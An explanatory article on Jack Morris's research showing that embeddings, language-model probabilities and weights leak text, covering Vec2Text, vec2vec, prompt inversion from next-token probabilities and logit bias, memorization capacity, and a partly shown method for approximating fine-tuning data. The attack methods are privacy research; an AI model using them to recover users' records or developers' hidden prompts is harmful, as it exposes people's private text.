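# Jack Morris's case that embeddings, model outputs and weights are not private

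## What Morris claims, and why numbers can hold text

Embeddings, model outputs and model weights are lists of numbers that a language model computes or stores. Jack Morris, a language-model researcher, argues that these numbers carry text, even though they look random to a person reading them, and that someone with the right tools can often recover some of it. If Morris is right, a company that shares such numbers is also sharing part of what its customers wrote.

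Morris, who publishes as John X. Morris, began research on language processing as an undergraduate at the University of Virginia and was then a resident at Google Brain, according to AI Engineer's *Jack Morris*, a conference profile. He completed a PhD at Cornell in 2025, where he worked with Alexander Rush and Vitaly Shmatikov, and was a student researcher at Meta's Fundamental AI Research group during the PhD. He is now a cofounder of Engram, which develops language models that learn an organization's own knowledge. The papers behind his claim are joint work. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), for example, has five authors, including Rush and Shmatikov.

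### A company that sends only embeddings

Suppose a company wants an outside firm to run searches over its customer files so its staff can ask questions about them. Software first splits each document into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. A neural network called an encoder passes the tokens through many layers of arithmetic and averages the results into one embedding, a fixed-length list of typically 768 numbers. The encoder is trained to give similar texts similar embeddings. The company keeps the documents and sends only the embeddings to the outside firm's vector database. When an employee asks a question, the encoder turns it into an embedding too, and the database finds the stored embeddings closest to it.

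A language model then writes the answer from the documents the search found. It writes one token at a time, and at each step it uses its weights to compute next-token probabilities, one for each token in its vocabulary. The weights are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. If the company later trains the model on its own files, the weights change in a way that depends on what the files contain.

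In *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, a 2024 article in The Gradient, Morris describes such a system from the point of view of the engineer who builds it. The company's privacy policy protects the documents, but the engineer sees only rows of random-looking numbers go out, and so has the impression that no text leaves the premises. Morris then asks whether it would be bad if an intruder copied the database, and whether the firm that hosts it could sell the contents to advertisers. Both answers depend on whether anyone can turn the embeddings back into text.

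In Latent Space's *Information Theory for Language Models*, a July 2025 podcast interview, Morris recalls being a second-year graduate student when vector-database startups were raising large sums and some applications had begun to exchange vectors in place of customer data. He wanted to know, "if someone hacks into a vector database, what do they actually find", and he says this question drove the work. He had reason to think the answer might be "a lot", because by a rough count an embedding has many more bits than a short text needs.

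### Activations and weights

Morris told Latent Space that a model stores dense information in two places, its activations and its weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input, and they include embeddings. Weights are the numbers it uses to do that computation, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Next-token probabilities belong with the activations because the model computes them for each input. The abstract for Morris's University of Virginia seminar, *Inverting Language Models*, likewise groups embeddings with next-token probabilities in discussing how much information a model's outputs contain about its inputs.

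The division matters for privacy because the two stores hold different people's text. An embedding of a customer's letter can reveal that letter, while weights can reveal what the developer trained on, no matter who is using the model. The technical problem also differs, because an embedding comes from one document and the weights are a compressed mixture of an entire training set. Morris describes going from weights back to text as really hard.

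### Information that a reader can use

Morris borrows an idea to explain how numbers can look random and still hold text. He asks the listener to imagine two files, one containing a paragraph about New York City in plain English and the other containing the same paragraph encrypted, so that it looks like random letters. The files hold the same amount of information by the classical measure, which Claude Shannon devised for communication systems, but the first is clearly much easier to extract information from.

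The idea comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, who gave it an exact form. Let Y be the thing someone wants to know, X the data in hand, and V the set of prediction methods that this person can afford to run. Each method gives a probability to every possible answer, and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Write H(Y|X) for the lowest average error that any method in V reaches when it has X, and H(Y) for the lowest that any reaches without it. The usable information in X about Y is then the difference:

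usable information = H(Y) − H(Y|X), with both terms limited to methods in V.

The quantity equals Shannon's if V contains every conceivable method, but it may be far smaller if V contains only what a person or an ordinary computer can do. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, when the public key is known to everyone. A reader with unlimited computing power could work out the plain text from the encrypted text, so by Shannon's measure both are equally informative about any topic. A reader with realistic computing power learns almost nothing from the encrypted text until someone decrypts it. Processing can therefore create usable information, although it can never increase Shannon information.

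Whether an embedding in a vector database looks like random numbers depends on who is looking. An engineer who prints it learns almost nothing useful about the document, while an attacker who has trained a model on millions of pairs of texts and embeddings may learn a great deal. Comparing embeddings to encryption also overstates their security. Cipher designers try to defeat every practical method of reading a message without the key. An encoder has no key, and it can give similar texts similar embeddings without hiding the text.

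However, the theory does not settle how much text an attacker can get. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that a vector inside a neural network may hold a lot of information in so tangled a form that little of it is usable. Someone has to build a tool that reads text from the vector and measure how much it recovers, and a failed attempt is evidence only about the methods tried. Morris treats usable information as a way of looking at the problem. He told Latent Space that he doesn't think anyone yet knows what a "bit" is for deep learning models, and that he was finishing his PhD without having worked it out.

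### How much text fits

The total, at least, is easy to bound. In The Gradient Morris takes texts of 32 tokens, about 25 words, and an encoder that turns each into 768 numbers. At 32 bits per number the embedding has

768 × 32 = 24,576 bits,

or about 3 kilobytes. (An embedding of 1,536 numbers at 16 bits each comes to the same total.) Now take a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Picking out one of them takes log₂ 32,000 bits, which is just under 15, so a 32-token text needs at most

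32 × 15 = 480 bits.

That is about 2 percent of the embedding's capacity. Arbitrary strings of tokens stop fitting at roughly 1,640 tokens (24,576 divided by 15), because beyond that length there are more possible strings than possible embeddings.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) gives the same calculation as a general formula. A vector can hold at most d × b / log₂|V| tokens, where d is the count of numbers in the vector, b is the number of bits in each, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The formula assumes that every bit is free to carry text, but an encoder has to use its numbers to place similar texts near each other.

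English needs fewer than 15 bits per token, because the preceding words make most of the vocabulary unlikely, as they do after "the United States of". Kuratov and colleagues measured how much this helps. They froze a language model, placed a single adjustable vector in front of its input, and tuned that vector for one text at a time until the model could reproduce at least 99 percent of the text's tokens from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, one vector held 1,568 tokens from old books. It held just as much fan fiction published after the model's release, so memorization of the books during training does not explain the result. For random words, the limit fell to 792 tokens. The vector supplied a similar amount of information in each case, about 4,900 bits for the books and 4,500 for the random words, but it could hold about twice as many tokens of prose because the model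 can predict part of the prose without it.

The experiment also shows how far practice falls short of the bound. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, takes input vectors of 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the formula allows 1,931 tokens, but Kuratov and colleagues recovered at most 512. With other models of about that size, the maximum was as low as 128. A follow-up, *Progressive Cramming* (2026), traces the limit to the frozen model that reconstructs the text. This fits the idea that the amount of usable information depends on the reader's ability to extract it.

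None of this proves that a stolen embedding can be read. Kuratov and colleagues used a slow search to make each vector, solely to hold one text. A search engine's encoder computes an embedding in a single pass for a different purpose, and might discard word order, names or numbers that don't help it measure similarity. The bit count gave Morris reason to think inversion was possible. The evidence that it works on real encoders comes from experiments in which he and his colleagues recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly.

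### When two texts share an embedding

The same arithmetic limits how much text an embedding can hold, and Morris accepts this. When the interviewer from Latent Space suggested that longer texts must be harder to invert, he agreed, and said his group had a great advantage because it worked with short texts and large embeddings. If someone embeds a whole book as a vector of 500 numbers, he said, there is no way to get the whole book back. As in any lossy compression, different inputs would have to share an embedding, and no method could tell which of them had produced it. Five hundred 32-bit numbers hold 16,000 bits. *The Hobbit* has about 120,000 tokens, so it would not fit even if each token took only one bit.

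Morris also guessed that two books differing in one word would probably get exactly the same embedding. This does not follow from the counting argument. If there are more possible books than embeddings, some books must share an embedding, but those books need not be similar.

Morris had reason to expect embeddings to lose information because, as he explains in The Gradient, many networks contain a step called ReLU that replaces every negative number with zero. In his own experiments, though, he never found two texts with the same embedding. Wrong guesses at a text had embeddings very close to the true one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97 (1 would mean that they point in the same direction). His group could use that small difference to tell that a guess was wrong and to improve it.

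Later work on a related kind of model also counts against the guess. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors in a decoder-only language model, the kind that predicts each token from those before it. The proof treats the final vector as a smooth function of the weights. For any two prompts, the weight settings that produce identical vectors are so rare that random initialization has zero probability of picking one, and ordinary training does not move the model to one afterwards. The information that single steps discard matters less than it seems to, because texts are separate points, and a function can compress the space around them without mapping two of them to the same point.

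They also searched directly for collisions and found none among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, in any model they tried. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every token in the vocabulary to each, compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none.

The counting argument still holds because the proof concerns exact real numbers. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so some texts must share a vector once texts are long enough. The proof also requires smooth functions throughout, which excludes ReLU, and it covers the last vector of a decoder-only model, whereas Morris's examples are encoders that average over tokens. It is still an open question whether an encoder built for search gives a different vector to a book when one word is changed.

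Even when different texts produce distinct vectors, an attacker still needs a way to recover the text from them. Nikolaou and colleagues' method recovers prompts exactly, but it requires the model's internal vector for every position in the text. It tries candidate tokens for the first position until one reproduces the first vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. For a text of T tokens, this takes at most T times the vocabulary size in trials, whereas guessing whole texts could take the vocabulary size to the power T. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, run through the small model GPT-2, the method got every token right in an average of 28 seconds. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same setting, in which only one text matches the vectors and the difficulty is finding it efficiently.

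An intruder in a vector database has a harder task because the database stores only one vector per text and none of the intermediate ones. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that recovering the exact text from the final vector alone is possible in principle for the models they studied, but they leave finding an efficient method to future work.

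## Recovering text from embeddings

Two years before Nikolaou and colleagues published their proof, Morris and three Cornell colleagues found a way to recover text from the single embedding that a vector database stores. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, Vec2Text, which guesses the text, embeds the guess, and uses the difference between that embedding and the stored one to write a better guess.

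### Guess, embed, correct

Let φ be the encoder and e the stolen embedding. The attacker looks for the text x whose own embedding points most nearly in the same direction as e:

x̂ = arg max cos(φ(x), e), taken over all texts x.

If the cosine similarity reaches exactly 1, the attacker can treat x̂ as the original. There are too many possible texts to try them all, so Vec2Text uses two language models, each with about 235 million weights, to propose candidates.

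The first model generates text directly from an embedding. Morris and colleagues cut 5 million Wikipedia passages to 32 tokens each, embedded them, and trained the model to reproduce each passage from its embedding. Because a language model reads a sequence of vectors, a small network first expands the single embedding into 16 vectors. On its own, this model gets many of the words right, but in the main test its first guess never matched the passage exactly.

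The second model corrects the guess. It takes the current guess, the embedding of that guess, the target embedding, and the difference between the two embeddings. It then writes a new guess, the attacker embeds it, and the process repeats. The training data contain only single corrections, from the first model's guess to the true text, yet the model keeps improving a text over many rounds.

In the full version, the attacker keeps several guesses, b of them, at once. In each round, the second model writes b corrections of each guess, and the attacker embeds them all and keeps the b closest to the target. Morris and colleagues used up to 8 guesses and 50 rounds, which requires up to 64 encoder queries per round, or 3,200 per text.

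One of their examples is the opening line of a biography of Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist. Vec2Text recovered it in four rounds, counting the first guess as round one:

| Round | Birth date | Birthplace | Occupation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
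| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The third guess lacks only the comma after "August", and even that shows up in the embedding.

A fluent language model might produce a plausible biography without much help from the embedding, so the source of the improvement matters. In a separate comparison without the search, a corrector that saw the embedding of each guess got 52.0 percent of texts exactly right after 50 rounds, while one trained without that feedback got 4.2 percent. The first guess made little difference. The loop recovered 50.0 percent of texts in 20 rounds when it started from random tokens, and 51.6 percent when it started from the first model's guess.

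### From 92 percent to 8 percent

The best-known result, an exact match for 92 percent of texts, depends on using the full search on short texts encoded with GTR, an openly available retrieval model. The other rows below are for ada-002, an encoder OpenAI sells through its API. BLEU measures how closely the word sequences match, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Encoder and source | Tokens | Exact match, 50 rounds | Exact match, with search | BLEU, with search |
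|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, Wikipedia | 32 | 40.6% | 92.0% | 97.3 |
| ada-002, web passages | about 32 | 14.8% | 60.9% | 83.4 |
| ada-002, web passages | about 81 | 3.4% | 8.0% | 55.0 |

All three rows use new passages from the same collections that supplied the training text. When Morris and colleagues tested other collections, the scores depended heavily on length. Quora questions, averaging 16 tokens, scored a BLEU of 95.5, and the method recovered 66 percent of them exactly. News articles cut to 128 tokens scored 14.5. Unfamiliar material also lowered scores independently of length. Web passages of about 72 tokens scored 59.6, while passages of nearly the same length from a collection about climate claims scored 44.9.

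A low score can still mean a substantial leak. The recovered news articles scored 51.5 out of 100 on a measure of the tokens they share with the originals, regardless of order, so an attacker would see roughly half the words. The experiments only cover texts of up to 128 tokens, though many encoders accept thousands, and Morris and colleagues list longer documents as one limitation.

Their test on hospital notes shows most clearly why exact match is a poor measure of harm. They used a version of MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records stripped of real names, to which other researchers had added fake names. They kept notes that contained a name and cut them to 32 tokens. Although the attack had trained on Wikipedia, it recovered 89 percent of full names and 26 percent of the shortened notes in full. One reconstruction counts as a failure of exact recovery because it turns the surname Arntson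 into Arpson and scrambles some abbreviations, but it still correctly reports that an infant remains intubated.

### Newer encoders and smaller budgets

GTR and ada-002 are now old models. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) retrained Vec2Text for two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR for comparison. They tested texts of 60 to 80 characters, ignored differences in capitalization, and allowed only five correction rounds and no search, so their results are not comparable with the 92 percent.

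Elaasar and Lopes recovered more text from the newer encoders' embeddings than from GTR's in every category. They recovered 47.4 percent of health-related prompts from OpenAI's embeddings (14.8 percent from GTR's), 24.5 percent of general instructions (11.1), 14.4 percent of Wikipedia passages (9.0) and 9.8 percent of code snippets (6.0). Mistral's figures fell in between. The health prompts are questions people might put to a chatbot, not patient records, and stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of" may make them easier to guess. The study has no test without the embedding, so its results don't show how much the embedding revealed and how much the language model would have guessed anyway. They are still a practical reason not to assume that a newer encoder is safer.

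Training the attack on OpenAI's encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, and it requires many texts paired with their embeddings. In *Zero2Text*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested Vec2Text with only 1,000 such pairs, taken from an unrelated collection. Its reconstructions of web passages from their text-embedding-3-small embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to the originals.

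Kim and colleagues' own method needs no training beforehand. A general-purpose language model proposes continuations of the text, and a small encoder on the attacker's machine embeds them. A linear map converts those embeddings into estimates of what the target encoder would produce. The attacker sends only the most promising candidates to the real encoder, and uses the embeddings it returns to improve the map before choosing the next token. On the same passages, the method reached a cosine similarity of 0.70. It scored 17 out of 100 for matching words and word pairs, against 3 for Vec2Text with few training pairs. An attacker with no stolen text-embedding pairs can therefore recover some of the wording, but nothing near a faithful copy.

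Other work tries to remove the repeated queries. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes a model that reconstructs text by filling in masked tokens, guided by the embedding, instead of writing from left to right and re-embedding each attempt.

### If the encoder is private

Vec2Text assumes that the attacker knows which encoder made the embeddings and can query it many times. Morris and colleagues considered this realistic because so many companies use the same few encoders. Later attacks relaxed these requirements but did not eliminate them. Every reconstruction method compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) needs either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings.

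Morris says he kept hearing the objection that a company could tune its own encoder and keep it private, so nobody outside could embed a guess and check it. His group responded with vec2vec. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the first method to translate text embeddings from one encoder's space to another's without paired examples. The attacker has many embeddings from an unknown encoder, can't query it, and knows only that the embedded texts are in, say, English. If vec2vec can convert those embeddings into the ones a public encoder would have given the same texts, the attacker can use inversion tools made for known encoders.

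The translator has three parts. An adapter A₁ takes an unknown embedding u into a shared space, a common network T processes it there, and a second adapter B₂ takes the result into the known encoder's space:

F₁(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u))).

A matching function, F₂, translates in the opposite direction. Training would be simple with pairs of embeddings for the same texts, since each translation would have a correct answer. Jha and colleagues don't have these pairs, so they train the functions to meet conditions that a good translation has to meet.

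A separate network learns to distinguish translations from genuine embeddings of the known encoder, and the translator trains until that network can hardly tell them apart. The same adversarial training takes place in the shared space. This makes the translations plausible as a group, but an individual embedding could still be translated to one that belongs to a different text. The training therefore also requires that a round trip between the two encoders' spaces return roughly the original embedding, F₂(F₁(u)) ≈ u, and that two similar embeddings be equally similar after translation. An embedding sent into the shared space and straight back to its own must also come back nearly unchanged. For one pair of encoders, vec2vec matched 91 percent of embeddings to the right text. Removing any one of the round-trip condition, the similarity condition or the adversarial training in the shared space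 reduced that to zero.

### How well the translation works

In the main test, Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million embeddings per encoder, made from separate sets of short passages in a Wikipedia-based collection. They then translated 8,192 new embeddings at a time and checked whether the genuine embedding nearest to each translation came from the same text. For encoders built on different base models, it did in 82 to 100 percent of cases, and the average cosine similarity between the translation and the correct embedding was 0.74 to 0.87. They cite a similarity as high as 0.96 in the paper's introduction, but the highest in their main results is 0.92, for two related encoders. With Qwen, a much larger encoder with 4 billion weights, the match rate was about 90 percent among 1,024 candidates after 20 days of training.

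When two encoders shared a base model, their embeddings could be matched correctly at least 99 percent of the time without translation. This weakens the objection about private tuning, since a company that tunes an encoder usually starts from a public model. Extending the result to privately tuned encoders is still an inference, because Jha and colleagues used only public encoders and treated one as unknown.

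This version of the attack also needs a large stolen database. With 50,000 embeddings from the "unknown" encoder and a million from the known one, vec2vec found the right match 81 percent of the time. With 10,000 from the "unknown" encoder, the rate fell to 1 percent. The attacker can easily generate the million embeddings from the known encoder.

Training was also unreliable. Jha and colleagues trained from fifteen random starting points for two unrelated encoders, and only three runs reached 80 percent accuracy within the time allowed, compared with fourteen for related encoders. Their main results are from the best of several runs. An attacker without paired embeddings could not measure accuracy this way and would need some other sign that a run had worked.

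Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, calls the original "expensive and unstable" and replaces the contest between networks with a simpler procedure:

1. Sort each encoder's embeddings into 20 clusters and pair up the clusters so that the similarities among them agree as well as possible. Repeat this 30 times to even out mistakes.
2. Describe every embedding by its similarity to the paired cluster centers, and use these descriptions to find rough counterparts across the two encoders.
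3. Fit a rotation that carries one set onto the other, find better counterparts, and fit it again.

With about 26,000 embeddings per side, this took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needs one to seven days on a graphics processor. It found the right match 96 to 100 percent of the time, including for pairs on which vec2vec had done relatively badly. Vec2vec's long running time and instability are therefore weak reasons to think embeddings are safe. But Dar drew both sides from the same collection of text, so the clusters had natural counterparts. An attacker who doesn't know what a stolen database is about may not be able to find similar text to match it against. The experiment also measured only alignment and didn't recover any text.

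### Do encoders share a geometry?

There is no obvious reason why a simple rotation should map one encoder's output onto another's. Jha and colleagues base their hope on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that models converge on the same way of representing the world as they grow. In the vec2vec paper, Jha and colleagues make the stronger claim that models with the same training objective and the same kind of data converge so closely that one can learn to translate between them without knowing which embeddings correspond.

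Later work supports parts of this. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies models that learn from pairs of inputs treated as two views of the same thing. It proves that, in an idealized setting, separately trained models learn the same embedding up to a rotation if their pairs relate the same underlying states of the world. When the pairs differ, the size of the mismatch limits how far the embeddings can diverge, so a private encoder that treats unusual pairs of inputs as similar could be harder to translate. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026), one rotation per person aligned different people's brain responses to images without paired data, which is consistent with the strong hypothesis within vision.

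Text encoders seem to agree more on the distances between similar texts than on the distances between dissimilar ones. In *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared the distances between the same texts in Mistral's and OpenAI's embeddings. For texts close together, the distances in one space predicted those in the other well, with a correlation above 0.8 on one benchmark. For texts far apart, the correlation fell to about zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that a single transformation of the whole space is unreliable when two databases only partly overlap. Dar's high match rates are compatible with this, because the right text can be the nearest one even when the translation is some way off. After the best rotation, Dar's translated embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.49 to 0.71 to their targets, though this figure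 runs low because the method first subtracts the average embedding.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different models align, but rejects the Platonic account as unmotivated, partly because that account does not make clear what the models are supposed to converge on. The attack does not depend on resolving this philosophical dispute, because it only requires a translation accurate enough to preserve the information the attacker wants, for the particular encoders and documents involved.

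### What the translated embeddings gave away

Medical records were a much harder test than Wikipedia. Jha and colleagues applied their Wikipedia-trained translators to 8,192 records from a version of MIMIC, and for unrelated encoders the right match ranked first only 1 to 60 percent of the time. Between GTR and an encoder called E5, cosine similarity averaged 0.82 even though the right record ranked 1,414th on average. Hospital records resemble one another, so a translated embedding can be close to many of them without identifying the right one.

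To test whether the translations at least revealed diagnoses, Jha and colleagues ranked 2,673 disease descriptions by their similarity to each translated record. For unrelated encoders, the top ten included at least one correct description for 9 to 36 percent of records. The figure was 3 to 20 percent without translation, and 76 to 100 percent with genuine embeddings from a single known encoder. For related encoders, translation always lowered the score, in one case from 83 to 68 percent. The translated embeddings therefore reveal some medical information, but far less than an attacker would obtain by knowing the encoder.

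Jha and colleagues translated the embeddings of 50 emails from Enron, the defunct energy company whose internal messages are public, and applied an inversion method that three of the four researchers had developed earlier. The method is "zero-shot", meaning it works on embeddings from any encoder without a model trained for that encoder, though it does have to query the known encoder. They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original email. For the best pair of encoders, the answer was yes for 80 percent of the emails.

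That figure includes partial disclosures, even when most of the message is missing. For example, an email saying that an expense report was ready for approval came back as a phrase about an "upcoming expense statement", which counts as a leak. Other reconstructions contained names, dates, financial details and a lunch order. Jha and colleagues give no rate of exact recovery for translated embeddings. They describe the reconstructions as imperfect and leave the design of a specialized inverter to future work.

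## What model outputs and weights give away

A company that never shares an embedding may still expose text through its language model's next-token probabilities. Many applications place a hidden prompt in front of whatever the user types. This prompt can contain a customer's records as well as the developer's instructions. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and colleagues studied whether someone can work out the prompt from the probabilities alone.

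Morris and his co-authors first checked that a model's next-token probabilities contain information about earlier text. They replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and compared the probabilities before and after. Many tokens later, the probabilities of the most likely next tokens had hardly changed, but the exact values across the full list still differed. Much of the remaining information about the original word was in the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never choose.

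### Reading a prompt from probabilities

Morris and colleagues targeted the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Each of its predictions is a list of 32,000 probabilities. They took the logarithms of these probabilities, cut the list into 42 pieces, and used small networks to turn each piece into a vector that a second language model could read as if it were a word. They trained this second model, the inverter, to write out the prompt. Their collection held 2.33 million prompts, and they limited the text to 64 tokens.

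The inverter exactly recovered 26.6 percent of new prompts from the same collection, with a BLEU of 59. For the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations, it recovered 23.4 percent, with a BLEU of 58. An inverter given the chat model's written reply instead of its probabilities recovered none exactly. Asking the original model for its prompt worked well, with the best of 20 handwritten requests recovering 36.5 percent, but asking the chat model never produced an exact copy.

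The method was weak on names. A question about the Charles "Chick" Evans Memorial Scholarship was reconstructed as one about the "Charles E. Chen Scholarship Program", and a question about *Of Mice and Men* became one about *The Catcher in the Rye*. An attacker might therefore learn what a prompt was about but misidentify the person in it. Unfamiliar material was also harder to recover, and the chat model's exact recovery rate fell to 8.2 percent on a separate set of coding prompts and 6.6 percent on a set of conversational ones.

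### When a service hides the probabilities

Commercial services seldom return the whole list. Many do let a caller add a bias to a token's raw score, to make the model use that token more or less often. Suppose the service always returns the token with the highest score. The attacker picks a token and looks for the smallest bias that makes it the winner. That bias, b, equals the gap between the token's own score and the top score, and the gaps for all tokens give the probabilities:

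pᵢ = e^(−bᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−bⱼ).

Each query can halve the range in which the bias must lie. At 16 queries per token, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens takes about half a million queries. If the service picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the attacker can repeat the same request and count the results, but this is less efficient because unlikely tokens almost never appear.

Morris and colleagues tested several restrictions on how the model picks tokens. These weakened the attack but also made the output less faithful to the model's real predictions. The researchers advise providers to return only text and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, and they call this the "only foolproof" protection. That goes too far, because the search exploits services that always return their top token and still accept a bias. The provider has to remove the bias setting too.

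### Using more of the reply

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025), which Morris co-authored, roughly doubled the recovery rate. Its method, PILS, relies on the fact that a model multiplies an internal vector of D numbers by a fixed matrix to get one score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. Since D is much smaller than V, most of the resulting V probabilities are redundant, and slightly more than D of them are enough to recover the internal vector up to a linear transformation. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, that means about 4,600 probabilities instead of 100,277.

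The saving lets an attacker collect probabilities for many tokens of the reply, not just the first. This helps because some parts of a prompt affect only later parts of the reply. In one example, the inverter could not recover the word "afraid" until the model's reply had reached "fear".

| Target model | What the attacker uses | Exact match | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Probabilities, 1 step | 26.6% | 59.2 |
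| Llama 2 | Text only | 41.0% | 67.7 |
| Llama 2 | Probabilities, 32 steps | 51.2% | 79.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Probabilities, 1 step | 23.4% | 58.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Text only | 21.1% | 56.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Probabilities, 64 steps | 51.1% | 79.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Probabilities, 32 steps | 32.6% | 65.9 |

The text-only rows give results for a method that Morris published with Collin Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov in 2024. Those results show that withholding probabilities is not enough to protect a prompt.

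PILS did much worse on system messages, the standing instructions that developers most want to hide, with BLEU scores of 8 and 11 on two public collections. Nazir and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train chat models not to reveal such messages. The inverter also transferred poorly. After training on Llama 2 Chat, it scored 38 out of 100 for matching tokens on a model from another company, Mistral, where the text-only method scored 61. A provider can also block the attack by removing the bias setting, as some have done. The main results are for general instructions, so they do not measure how well PILS would recover a customer record from a long prompt.

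### How much a model can memorize

It is difficult to measure how much training text the weights hold, because a model can produce a sentence from its training data without having stored it. A model that gives the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have memorized the answer or learned to multiply. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by measuring compression. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits, namely the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives the text. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language:

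memorization of x = (bits needed with the reference model) − (bits needed with both models).

If the reference model predicts the text just as well, the trained model has memorized nothing particular to it.

To find a model's total capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on random data, which has no general patterns to learn, so any success at predicting it had to come from memory. They drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and a 64-token sequence carried 704. They made the datasets larger until the total number of memorized bits stopped rising. For models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, it leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a billion weights would hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes.

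Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 bits per weight to 3.83. The estimate is a lower bound, since a better training procedure might store more. It also depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which very small transformers memorized random labels and stored only about 0.8 bits per weight. Morris told Latent Space that his estimate was just a first measurement and that people would probably find it somewhat off.

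A rough calculation shows that a large model cannot store all of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorize about 0.002 bits per token if it spread its capacity evenly.

### Average examples and rare ones

Limited capacity does protect the typical training example. Morris and colleagues tested this with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular text was in the training data. Their version guesses "yes" whenever the model predicts the text unusually well. Against a model with 1.5 billion weights, the attack scored 96 out of 100 when the model had been trained on 19 million examples, 71 with 77 million and 55 with 171 million. Random guessing would score 50. A formula they fitted to these results predicts a score of 50 for any model trained on at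 least 100 tokens per weight, a group they say includes all contemporary language models.

Extraction also became harder as the training dataset grew. Models trained on very small datasets could always complete a 64-token training text from its first 32 tokens. With larger datasets, the success rate fell until it matched the rate for texts the model had never seen, so the remaining successes came from predictable wording. But a text can still be identifiable as training data when extraction fails. In some cases, membership inference scored 97 when extraction recovered nothing.

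These are averages, and models do not spread their capacity evenly. In a model of 20 million weights trained past its capacity on mostly English text, the examples with the rarest words were typically the most memorized. One Japanese sequence had the rarest words of all, and the model could reproduce it in full from a single token. Of the twenty most memorized sequences, 17 contained text in other languages. Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates beforehand, so repetition doesn't explain this. They did not test personal data, but an unusual name or an account number is also a rare string, so a model could memorize it even if the average score is 50.

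Carlini and colleagues in 2021 and Nasr and colleagues in 2023 extracted training examples from larger models by getting the models to generate them. The second study included models in commercial use. Morris and colleagues object to treating every such output as proof of memorization, because a suitable prompt can make a model produce almost any string. This objection matters for a common phrase or a sum, but it is weaker for a long passage with details that nobody could guess.

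### Finding similar documents from two checkpoints

Extraction recovers one example at a time, but Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to learn about a whole dataset. They assume a developer has released two checkpoints, a base model and the same model after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). The attacker has both checkpoints but not the fine-tuning data. The difference between the checkpoints shows the direction in which that data moved the weights.

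Their method, SELECT, doesn't reconstruct any text. It searches a public corpus for documents that would have moved the weights in the same direction:

1. For a classification task, use the fine-tuned model to label each candidate document.
2. Compute how training on each document would change the last layer of the base model, and of several artificial checkpoints between the base and fine-tuned models.
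3. Add documents one at a time, each chosen so that the combined change points as nearly as possible from the base model towards the fine-tuned one.

Choosing a group matters because the documents that match best individually tend to be near-duplicates of one another.

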